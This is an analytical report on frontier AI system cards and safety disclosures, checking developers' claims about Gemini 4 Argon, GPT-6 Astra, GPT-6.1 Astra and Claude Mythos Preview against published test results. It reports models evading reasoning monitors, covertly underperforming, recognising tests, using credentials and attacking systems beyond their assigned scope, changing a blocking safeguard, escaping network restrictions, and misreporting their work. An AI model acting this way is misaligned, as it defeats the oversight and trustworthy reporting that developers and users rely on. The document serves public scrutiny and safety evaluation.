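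Earlier in 2025, OpenAI published the system card for deep research, its tool for long web investigations, weeks after launching the tool, according to Fortune. OpenAI accepted that the tool warranted a card by publishing one, so the only problem was the delay. In the meantime, customers were using the tool without being able to read what the safety tests had found.

xAI took longer. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and the card is dated 20 August, 42 days later and the same day as the company's overdue safety framework. The card says "last updated", which leaves open the possibility of an earlier version. xAI doesn't appear to have given a public reason for the delay. It could not easily have used OpenAI's reason, because xAI wrote in the card that its models "push the frontier of AI capabilities".

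### From Gemini 3 to Gemini 4

Google did much better with its next flagship. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) announced the model on 18 November 2025, and Google DeepMind's list gives the same date for the Gemini 3 Pro card. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025) says that it provides more essential information than earlier cards. Google DeepMind also published a separate report on the severe risks covered by its Frontier Safety Framework.

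Outside testing was still a weak point. thezvi complained that Google had not named the outside testers, who could have confirmed the basic facts on release day. On 11 December, 23 days after the release, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the experts who had helped test its models, including Gemini 3.

In July 2026, Google said of Gemini 4 that it had "started our most ambitious pre-training run yet" and was excited by the progress (quoted in Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4*). Unlike the 2023 statement about the first Gemini, the quoted sentence does not promise safety testing.

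The claims worth checking come from *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), which announced the first model of the new family on 30 September. At first, only selected cybersecurity defenders in Google's Fairwind Program could use the model. The Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* lists safety claims in four areas. Google's list of cards dates the Argon card 13 October, the same day the company published a safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

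According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the system card has 14 pages and a separate safety report has 217. The table compares the September claims with Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) and thezvi's reading of it. "Prompt injection" means hiding instructions in material a model will read, such as a web page, so that the model obeys an attacker.

| Claim on 30 September | What Google published in October | Mark |
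|---|---|---|
| Internal and external red teams tested the defences against cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse | Sections on outside testing, on what the safeguards cover and on attempts to bypass them | Shown in part; thezvi often couldn't tell what the report's scores meant |
| Argon is Google's most resilient model yet against indirect prompt injection | Better results than Gemini 3.8 Flash on all tests; Argon resisted attacks "in most test scenarios" | Shown against one earlier model |
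| Google monitors the model's written reasoning and actions, and stops it when necessary | A description of both monitors and a response team; Argon can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive | Changed, because the report adds an important weakness |
| High-risk training and evaluations take place in sealed, isolated sandboxes | A description of how Google hardens and scans its training environments | Asserted |

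According to thezvi, evading the monitors makes Argon worse at hard tasks, which makes the weakness in monitoring less alarming. But someone who read only the September claim would not have known about the weakness.

The comparison should also cover risks that appear in the card but not in the announcement, since these may be the most important findings. Google wrote in the report that it could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching three of its capability thresholds. One covered significant help with serious cyberattacks, and another covered information about biological weapons. The third covered stealth and "situational awareness" (a model's understanding of its own circumstances), which could help a model evade human oversight. The September claims, as The Free Press Journal lists them, covered defences but not how close the model was to these thresholds.

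"Without safeguards" matters here because Google said in September that trusted defenders and its own teams would get Argon without its cyber guardrails. Tests of how well the guardrails resist attack are irrelevant for those users. In their case, protecting the public depends on whom Google chooses to trust and whether anyone can steal or borrow a defender's access.

The report also covers use inside Google, where thousands of employees were working with Argon by the end of September. According to its headings, the company found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, and some parts of the research were becoming automated while humans remained involved. Few earlier cards addressed a model's effect on AI research, but outsiders could read Google's findings only after internal use was well under way.

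Whether Argon had a card "on release day" depends on which release is meant. The card was probably timed for wider access in October, but cyber defenders had the model 13 days before the card's listed date. This gap is worth checking because of California's disclosure law. An earlier version of the card may exist, since the list labels its dates as updates.

Google also said in September that it was "actively engaged" in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*. A system card can't fully verify that claim, but the government could confirm it.

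### Later models and other developers

By late November Google had replaced Argon. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* counts Neon as the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, after Argon, Carbon and Hydrogen. Google said Neon keeps "Carbon-level" protections against severe misuse. According to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*, Google had earlier said Carbon builds on the same safety and security measures as Argon.

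These claims rely on the October report on Argon, which can't establish that the later models are equally safe. On CWE-bench, a test of fixing software vulnerabilities, Carbon scored 71% and Argon 68%. If a model becomes better at hacking while its safeguards stay the same, each failure of the safeguards can do more harm. Readers need new capability results for each model and evidence that the old safeguards still work on it.

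Google DeepMind's list, whose newest entry is dated 5 November, has no cards for Carbon, Hydrogen or Neon. The cards may still exist, because such lists can lag behind releases, and the release post may link to them. Google DeepMind says that its model cards only summarise the results in its safety reports, so a reader who wants the full results needs the safety report too.

Other developers now publish comparable documents under different names. xAI covered malicious use and loss of control in its Grok 4.20 card of April 2026, and assessed the model's abilities in cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and weapons of mass destruction. Samadi includes Meta's *Safety & Preparedness Report* for Muse Spark in his comparison. But a developer that publishes such a document for one model may not do the same for the next. To check Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7, Muse Spark 1.3 or Mistral Large 4, a reader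 has to look for a card on that exact version and compare the date it was first published with the date customers got access.

### The developer chooses the tests

The developer chooses what goes into a system card, even one that is long and published on time. thezvi found that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, in a way that always put Argon ahead. The clearest case was sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

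A company can change what readers conclude about a new model by choosing which earlier model to compare it with, even if its figures are accurate. Suppose an old model flatters users in 10% of conversations, a more recent one in 4%, and the new one in 6%. The new model flatters users 40% less often than the old one but 50% more often than the recent one. Recording the same comparison model for every measure, wherever the figures exist, makes such choices visible.

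The pass mark for a safety test can matter as much as the test itself. Google's card summarises Argon's red-team results as having "satisfied required launch thresholds". Without knowing those thresholds, a reader can tell that Google was satisfied with the results but can't judge whether they were good enough.

A precise figure may be no easier to check than a vague claim. Google reported that Neon passed 99.2% of its internal tests of honesty in agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). If the tests resemble real work, an agent with that pass rate would fail on honesty in about 800 of 100,000 tasks. Outsiders can't repeat the tests or judge how closely they resemble real work, so the claim remains an assertion.

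A test can also be too easy because the attacker doesn't adapt. Samadi discusses a Google DeepMind report on prompt injection, which says that a fixed set of attacks can create false confidence because real attackers change their methods when one fails. When a system card gives the share of attacks that a model resisted, it helps to check whether the attackers could adapt.

### A model may recognise the test

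A model may behave better than usual when it recognises a test, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Google's report on Argon has a section on both possibilities in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If a model hid its abilities in these areas, the company could apply weaker safeguards than the model needs.

Google recently measured this problem in Argon. By thezvi's account, awareness of being evaluated was "much higher" in Argon than before. The effect on its behaviour was unclear, with evidence in both directions. In one case Argon considered hijacking a compiler, the software that turns code into a working program, but decided against it, writing in its reasoning that otherwise "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper".

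Argon did the right thing in that test, but its reason might not apply when it believes nobody is studying it. On the other hand, a model that always suspects a test might always behave well. Researchers can't tell which is the case just by counting good outcomes in tests.

The effect on a published rate can be large. In the earlier example, a model took a forbidden shortcut in 4 of 1,000 test jobs, a rate of 0.4%. Suppose it recognised 600 of those jobs as tests and took no shortcuts in them. All four shortcuts then came from the other 400 jobs, so its rate on jobs it treated as real was 1%, two and a half times the published figure.

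To make that correction, the developer has to know which jobs the model recognised as tests. Researchers can count the cases where the model writes its suspicion in its reasoning, but that count is a minimum because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. If a card gives separate misbehaviour rates for jobs with and without a written suspicion, readers can at least see whether the rates differ.

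## A worked example: OpenAI's Astra from first warning to outside tests

OpenAI warned the public about Astra 27 days before releasing it and published a long system card the day it came out. A government institute then tested the model, and its results seem to contradict one of OpenAI's main safety claims.

### Three statements in 27 days

OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. It had come to that conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests. The phrase commits OpenAI to very little, because it means only that the tests so far had not excluded the dangerous abilities, which an outsider could hardly have refuted.

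OpenAI also listed five steps. Two are promises that it "will" work with governments and outside organisations on tests and "will" give those testers recommended security controls. The other three are status claims about steps OpenAI described as under way or finished: stricter security, a pause on Astra work that didn't meet the new rules, and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent.

On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. One piece of evidence was a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known software flaws. Astra's training data might have included information about some of those flaws, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws made public more recently, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's experts also watched Astra find and exploit unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

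The outside company Irregular got a slightly different result. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes its tests on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, in which Astra did much better than Sol but solved none of the hardest "Elite" challenges. According to OpenAI's card, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven Elite ones. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These results don't refute the Critical designation, because a model that could solve a third of such Elite challenges would still fail all seven about 6% of the time. But the claim that Astra can defeat hardened systems rests mainly on OpenAI's own experts.

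OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, along with its *Safety overview* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Six of the overview's seven points describe improvements or added protections. In the other, the fifth, OpenAI admits that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol.

OpenAI revised the card on 9, 22 and 29 September. The summary at the top of the current card includes a sentence directing readers to the limits of the alignment tests, including that Astra may recognise that it is being tested. That sentence isn't in the separate overview dated 3 September, so OpenAI probably added it after the release. A reader who saved only the later card would think the company had been more cautious on release day than it was.

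### Marking the promises

The table compares what OpenAI said before release with what it published in the card.

| Date | Promise or claim | What the card contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Stricter security, including isolated test environments, restricted networks and encrypted weights | A description of these controls | Not checkable |
| 7 August | A pause on Astra work that doesn't meet the new rules | A statement that such work stopped until it complied | Not checkable |
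| 7 August | Monitoring of all Astra agents inside the company | A statement that monitoring covers all tool use, and tests that show its weaknesses | Not checkable |
| 7 August | Capability tests by "relevant government agencies and select AI safety organizations" | Results from one government body and several private groups | Partly kept |
| 7 August | Recommended security controls for outside testers | No account of what OpenAI recommended | Not checkable |
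| 1 September | Limited access to the most advanced cyber features | Access rules, and completion rates with and without special access | Kept, on OpenAI's figures |
| 1 September | Monitoring that stops unauthorised actions in the released product | Monitoring of most products, with some requests it cannot pause | Partly kept |
| 1 September | Details of safety, security and alignment testing in the system card | Extensive results, published on release day | Kept |

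OpenAI didn't clearly break any of these promises, but outsiders can't check half of them. Most of the ones they can't check concern work inside the company, which only an embedded evaluator could see. On 20 September, 17 days after the release, a research model escaped OpenAI's network restrictions, which counts against the security claim. In August, OpenAI had listed restricted network access as one of its controls, though it had not promised that its isolation would never fail.

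For anyone who didn't want to rely on OpenAI's word, the most important promise was outside testing. OpenAI had said that "agencies", in the plural, would test Astra's capabilities. The only government body with results in the card is the UK's AISI, which studied whether Astra stays within its instructions and how easily people could monitor it. The card contains no government results on how well Astra can hack. The US government's CAISI may have tested Astra privately, but the card doesn't name it.

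The outside testers also had little time. Apollo Research had three days, and could read the model's reasoning for two of them. AISI couldn't finish its planned tests of how well people can monitor Astra when it works as an agent.

The access limits are easier to confirm. OpenAI measured how often Astra completed requests to show that a software flaw can be exploited. Defenders need such demonstrations, but attackers use them too. Astra completed 2.4% of these requests with the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. Even with Daybreak Blue, it completed only 3.5% of a set of more aggressive requests. Security researchers with ordinary accounts can roughly check the 2.4% figure.

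OpenAI said on 1 September that if the monitor flagged a task running through the API (the interface for other companies' software), "the task will stop". Two days later it wrote in the card that this isn't true of every request. Some API requests arrive without the information that links them to earlier ones, so the system can raise an alert but can't pause the conversation. The monitor also runs alongside the model without approving each step in advance, so harm can occur before it intervenes.

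According to the card, an internal report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI doesn't say what the group recommended.

### What the card says against the model

OpenAI's monitors depend heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, so they work less well if the model can control what it writes there or can reason without writing it down. Astra is better than its predecessors at both.

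To measure models' control over their reasoning, OpenAI gave them ordinary questions with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. AISI measured how much mathematics the models could do without written reasoning. Astra had a 50% chance of solving problems with a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, although AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

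Another experiment raises doubts about other results in the card. OpenAI told both models to do badly in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that was looking for this and could read the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Its findings that Astra was below the Critical level in biology and below the High level in AI self-improvement both assume that the model was trying to do well.

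There is no evidence that Astra underperformed without being told to. Monitors did much better when they had access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning. In tests where OpenAI asked Astra to secretly sabotage the company's systems, a specialised monitor with the full record missed almost nothing, but OpenAI's normal monitoring sometimes failed to treat the sabotage as urgent. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning in innocent-looking text.

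OpenAI responded with a new promise that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It didn't say what the limit was or which measurement it would use, so for now nobody outside the company could tell if a later model crossed it. OpenAI said it would share more in the coming months.

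The comparisons that favour Astra also need care. OpenAI had advertised that Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, while Sol refused 59%. OpenAI explains in the card that the prompts came from automated attackers built to defeat earlier models, so a low score for Sol was to be expected. On cyber conversations taken from real use, Astra scored slightly lower than Sol for safety, 0.970 against 0.983 out of 1.

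A simulation of 54,218 programming tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to earlier models produced a stronger result. The company's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's attempts and 34 of Astra's, a drop of 53%. If the two counts are treated as independent, the 95% range for the drop is about 30% to 69%, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Astra's flagged cases included using a service's credentials without permission and changing a safeguard that blocked a requested task. Astra also searched for credentials more often than Sol.

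Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of these simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. In Apollo's tests, Astra's rate was 41.1%, rising to 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested and there was so little time for testing.

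### Two tests of staying in bounds

The figure that attracted the most attention came from a test OpenAI built after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. Those models had been working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model must use a software flaw to retrieve a hidden file. OpenAI took some of the hardest exercises and planted a second file in a neighbouring system outside the assignment. Nothing explicitly prohibited the model from attacking that system, but a well-behaved model should understand that it was out of bounds. Researchers call such a decoy a honeypot.

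On 1 September OpenAI reported that Sol went after the honeypot in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The card gives 55.4% for Sol, and 59.6% in an updated version of the test on 22 September, with Astra at zero each time.

AISI's test also grew out of real incidents. During the summer, AISI compared two practice networks in 122 runs with seven models and found agents acting outside the exercise. The agents had live internet access but no explicit instructions about what they could use it for. OpenAI later wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests.

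The new test recreates that ambiguity in a simulation. Astra gets a difficult hacking exercise that earlier attempts have failed to solve, and internet access appears to be on by accident. Other language models write the responses to Astra's actions, so it cannot reach any real system. AISI then looks for supply-chain attacks on projects unrelated to the exercise. These attacks reach a target through software that the target depends on.

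The card already included early results, in which a clearer instruction removed nearly all of Astra's attacks on outside projects. Astra attacked them in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%, 95% interval 9.5% to 15.2%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%, 95% interval 0.1% to 1.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly.

However, OpenAI's card gave no result for Sol on this test. On release day, readers could learn that Astra sometimes attacked outsiders in simulation, but not that it did so more often than its predecessor, Sol.

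On 28 September, AISI announced that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gave the rates as 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol.

| | OpenAI's honeypot test | AISI's September report |
|---|---|---|
| Target that was out of bounds | Planted services next to the assigned target | Unrelated software projects on a simulated internet |
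| Version of Astra | Tested before release; updated test on 22 September | A pre-release version |
| Cyber safeguards | Not blocking | Classifiers off |
| What counted | A substantial attack, successful or not | A completed attack, according to The Next Web |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% | 6.3% |
| Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

### Why the two models changed places

Chance is the first explanation to check. If AISI ran both models the same number of times, it must have run each at least 48 times, since that is the smallest number that gives 29.2% and 6.3% after rounding, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. Even with 48 runs each, the 95% intervals would be 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, which don't overlap. With 500 runs each, they would be 25% to 33% and 4.5% to 8.8%. These intervals assume that the runs are independent, which may not hold if AISI repeated a few scenarios many times.

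OpenAI doesn't state the number of honeypot runs in the text of the card, but it says that Astra solved its assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of them, which requires at least 75 runs. With no attacks in 75 runs, Astra's true attack rate could be as high as about 4%. That is still far below Sol's rate, so luck is a poor explanation for either ranking.

The safeguards don't explain the reversal either. Both organisations kept OpenAI's cyber protections from interfering, so neither result describes the released product.

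AISI and OpenAI may have tested different checkpoints. AISI had a pre-release version, and if it lacked some of the later alignment training, the released model might do better. But OpenAI's first figure, published on 1 September, must also have come from an unreleased version. A reader would need to know which checkpoint each organisation used to judge this explanation.

The definition of an attack could matter more. OpenAI counted a substantial attack on the honeypot whether or not it worked. If AISI counted only completed attacks, its figures combine how often a model starts an attack with how skilled it is at completing one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Sol starts an attack in 42% of runs and completes 15% of those, while Astra starts one in 36.5% of runs and completes 80%. Sol's published rate would be 6.3% and Astra's 29.2%, almost five times as high, although Sol started attacks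 more often. However, AISI's summary refers to "attack activity", which could include unfinished attempts. Separate rates for attempts and completed attacks would show how much of the gap comes from skill.

Astra most likely did much better than Sol in one test and worse in the other because the tasks differ. In OpenAI's test, the forbidden shortcut is part of the testers' own equipment, and using it is a form of cheating. OpenAI says it built no honeypots for training, but its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. This is a guess, but those penalties might have covered more cases of interfering with a test than of misusing strangers' property, so Astra may have learned to avoid the former better than the latter.

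In a subset of runs that AISI chose because they were more likely to lead to trouble, Astra considered the scope of the exercise in its reasoning every time and often went beyond it anyway. It frequently asked the user for permission, but sometimes carried on after receiving only automated messages. It seems to have treated the missing instruction about the internet as open to interpretation, which fits the sharp drop when AISI made the instruction clearer.

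Finally, Astra may have realised that the situations were artificial. AISI says that Astra often considered whether its environment was a simulation and sometimes noticed mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it knows that nothing is real, AISI's figure exaggerates the danger. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly called parts of their surroundings simulated before acting outside their instructions. A model that attacks whenever it believes it is in a simulation would be dangerous if it were sometimes wrong.

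The same doubt applies to OpenAI's zero, since a model may avoid a trap only because it detects one. The card contains weak evidence against this explanation. Astra's written speculation about the honeypot test was mostly about whether the assigned problem was impossible. Sol also speculated about a trap, but attacked anyway. However, Astra writes down less of its reasoning than Sol does, so it could have suspected a trap without mentioning it.

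AISI's figures for Astra rose from 12.0% in the card to 29.2% in the September report. The second figure comes from only 48 runs, but the two uncertainty intervals still don't overlap, so AISI had probably changed something, such as the scenarios, the instructions, the scoring or the checkpoint. The 29.2% should therefore be compared only with Sol's 6.3%, not with the earlier 12.0% or any result from OpenAI's test.

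### OpenAI's response, and which claims survive

OpenAI responded to AISI's early findings mainly by publishing them in its own card, along with AISI's reservations about simulations. On 9 September it expanded the card's discussion of the limits of its tests, which now states that a zero rate on the honeypot "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary" in real settings. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, made much the same point, that the results show Astra behaved better in the tested settings but do not show that it will respect its scope everywhere.

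OpenAI still says in the card that Astra is better aligned than Sol, and that this makes it confident in releasing a model that is harder to monitor. On 29 September, the day after AISI's report, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and can work for long periods without supervision. The appendix includes new honeypot results, again with no confirmed attacks, but does not discuss AISI's supply-chain test. OpenAI had halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September.

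OpenAI's heading in the overview, "GPT‑6 Astra is better aligned than GPT‑5.6 Sol", has no conditions attached. AISI found a situation in which Astra behaved worse than Sol, which contradicts the heading if it means that Astra behaves better in every situation. If the heading means that Astra behaves better on average, AISI's result only qualifies it, because one deliberately difficult scenario can't establish an average. OpenAI's wording of 1 September is easier to defend. It said that "in our evaluations" Astra was far more likely than Sol to stay within its authorised scope, which is still true of those evaluations.

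There is fairly good evidence that Astra usually obeys *explicit* restrictions. It attacked outside projects in only 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out the internet more clearly. But the card gives no matching figure for Sol, its predecessor, so we can't tell whether Astra obeys such restrictions more often. Even a 0.4% rate would matter for a model that performs a great many such tasks, and people often forget to write down restrictions that seem obvious to them.

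AISI's report doesn't contradict OpenAI's result of zero on the honeypot test, which AISI didn't repeat, or the drop in flagged programming tasks. Because the classifiers were off, the report also gives no evidence against OpenAI's claim that its safeguards are sufficient for release. But the findings make those safeguards more important, since OpenAI calls alignment its main protection against harmful actions by the model and treats monitoring as a second layer.

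When OpenAI published the card, AISI was running further experiments on whether Astra's belief that it was in a simulation affected its behavior. If Astra attacked just as often when it showed no sign of suspecting a simulation, the finding would be much more worrying. OpenAI could help by giving AISI the honeypot test and running AISI's scenarios itself, with the same checkpoint and definition of an attack.

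## When the announced model is withheld or never released

OpenAI published a long system card for GPT-6 Astra because it released the model. It planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but dropped the plan after its own safety tests. The public knows the results of those tests only from a few remarks to a newspaper.

Most disclosure duties apply only when a model is released, including OpenAI's promise to publish its findings, California's transparency report and the EU's Model Report. If a company cancels a model or keeps it for its own staff, these duties never take effect, so the company breaks no promise by publishing nothing. The legal duties that cover internal use mostly produce confidential reports.

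The missing results also distort the public record. Suppose a company trains five models in a year, withholds the two that deceived their testers most, and publishes accurate model cards for the other three. Withholding the two was the right decision, but anyone who used the cards to estimate how often the company's training produces a deceptive model would count none in three instead of two in five.

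The table shows how little companies have said about four models that they promised or planned but didn't release.

| Model | Planned release | Company's public reason for not releasing it | Explanation from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Opus | "Later this year" (June 2024) | None | Too small an improvement for its cost |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | No date; still training in April 2025 | None | Disappointing performance |
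| Gemini 3.5 Pro | June 2026 | None | A decision to focus on Gemini 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | October 2026 | It fell short on staying within its instructions and on reporting its work | The same, with more detail |

### Claude 3.5 Opus and Llama 4 Behemoth

When Anthropic introduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said that a smaller model, Haiku, and a larger one, Opus, would follow later that year. Only Haiku was released. In the autumn Anthropic removed the promise from its website. A spokesperson told Bloomberg this was a marketing decision to list only available models. In November Amodei said the company still planned to release 3.5 Opus, but he gave no date. The next Opus model was Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025.

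Two outside accounts disagree about what went wrong. Bloomberg's anonymous source said Anthropic had trained the model and found it better than the previous Opus, but not by as much as it should have been given its size and cost. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in December 2024 that the model performed well and that Anthropic was using it to improve Sonnet, which was cheaper to run. Amodei wrote the following month that no larger model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He dated that training to early 2024, so he seems to have meant the original June version, and his denial may not cover the October update.

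Both accounts attribute the decision to cost, and neither mentions a safety problem. If Claude 3.5 Opus was large enough, Anthropic's policy at the time called for testing it for dangerous abilities even without a release, but the company published no model card for it.

In April 2025 Meta described Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters that was still training, and said it already beat GPT-4.5 and other leading models on several science and mathematics tests. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had delayed the release because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. In July the New York Times reported that training had finished, that the results had disappointed Meta, and that leaders of Meta's new superintelligence laboratory had discussed abandoning the model. Meta doesn't appear to have announced or explained a cancellation.

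No reporting suggests that Meta found a risk serious enough to block the release under its safety framework. But Meta published no safety results for Behemoth, so the only evidence that safety played no part is the lack of reports that it did.

### Gemini 3.5 Pro

At Google's developer conference in May 2026, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that Gemini 3.5 Pro would come out in June, but it didn't. 凤凰网's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026) reported that the model appeared in July on Arena, a site where people compare AI models, and that one user said it vanished after 30 minutes, by which time he had completed only one drawing test. The article also reported SemiAnalysis's claim in August that Google might have shelved the model and could start promoting Gemini 4 early to fill the gap.

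Google confirmed the cancellation on 30 September, the day it announced Gemini 4 Argon. A Reuters report in The Business Times, *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*, attributes the confirmation to a spokesperson but gives no reason for the decision. During the delay, the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, stepped aside and several leaders of the Gemini project left. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* concluded that Google "clearly chose" to focus on Gemini 4. This is a sensible guess, since Google had started training Gemini 4 by July, but Google hasn't confirmed it.

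In August, SemiAnalysis noted that Google ranked eighth among AI laboratories on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several benchmarks. A company that far behind would normally be eager to sell a better model, so Google may have decided that Gemini 3.5 Pro wasn't much better, or that Gemini 4 would soon replace it.

Nobody has publicly connected the decision on Gemini 3.5 Pro with the safety incidents Engadget mentions. Engadget cites a September Wall Street Journal report that Gemini models had escaped a test environment and hacked three companies. Google had missed its June date long before that report appeared.

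### GPT-6.1 Astra

Of the four models, GPT-6.1 Astra is the only one whose developer publicly said it was withheld for safety reasons. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to users. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and that it also went beyond its assigned tasks without checking with the user.

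Jain also described a trade-off. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone than its predecessor to "laziness", a tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. Persistence is useful in a model that has to finish long jobs alone. But if the only way left to finish a job is to use a password that nobody authorised, a more persistent model may be more likely to use it.

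The public evidence is limited. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* points out that the Journal didn't identify them. If the predecessor misreported its work in 2% of tasks, a new model that did so in 3% would fit this description, and so would one that did so in 30%. OpenAI also hasn't said what score would have met its standard.

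There also seems to be no public system card for the model. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists one for a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Terra, but not for GPT-6.1 Astra. This is weak evidence, because the page also omits the GPT-6.2 card, which does exist. The Terra card, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), gives an idea of what outsiders are missing. It has sections on deceiving users, respecting warnings and resisting the honeypot, the kinds of behaviour for which OpenAI held back the larger GPT-6.1 Astra.

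Mint reports that OpenAI said a different model, not GPT-6.1 Astra, got round its network restrictions on 20 September, eight days before the cancellation. Some readers assumed they were the same model. The incident may have made OpenAI more cautious in general, but it isn't evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, 50 days after the company shelved GPT-6.1. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI wrote that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. In some tests it was also better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

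OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 partly because of how the model reported its work, then released GPT-6.2, which had got worse at something very similar. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse, or may have failed on scope while GPT-6.2 didn't. OpenAI may also have lowered its standard for release. The GPT-6.1 results would probably settle the question, and OpenAI could publish them without giving anyone access to the model.

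### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 but documented it in a system card, which *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the card, dates to 7 April. The model had become known about two weeks earlier through an accidental leak. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New Model Is So Scarily Powerful It Won't Be Released* considers whether the leak was advertising, but finds that less likely because Anthropic later leaked the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, too.

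Anthropic wrote in the card that the model could, without human help, find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Because both attackers and defenders could use that ability, Anthropic gave the model to a small number of partners for defensive work only, to let them find and repair flaws first.

For the first time, Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available. The card covers capabilities, alignment and the risks in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A separate report assesses the risk of the model acting against its developers' wishes, which Anthropic rated "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic also admitted that it had discovered oversights late in its testing that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and rely too much on monitoring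 its reasoning. It had little reason to include this admission if it only wanted to advertise a powerful model.

Anthropic said that outside groups, including government organisations, had tested the model for cyber risk, loss of control, manipulation and help with weapons, but the card's section on external testing doesn't name them. Anthropic also said that many of its tests with objective scores had become too easy for the model, so its conclusions relied more on trends and on what its staff reported.

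### How far the outside test supports the restriction

AISI tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network. The model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few for a precise rate. With 3 successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%. Even the low end is impressive for such a long task, because a single unrecoverable failure ends the attempt. If every step had the same chance of success and the model couldn't retry, it would need to succeed at about 96% of steps to finish 30% of the time. At 90% per step, it would finish only about 3% of the time. A real attacker can often retry, so these figures overstate the reliability needed for each step, but they show why small differences in reliability between models can lead to large differences in how often they finish long tasks.

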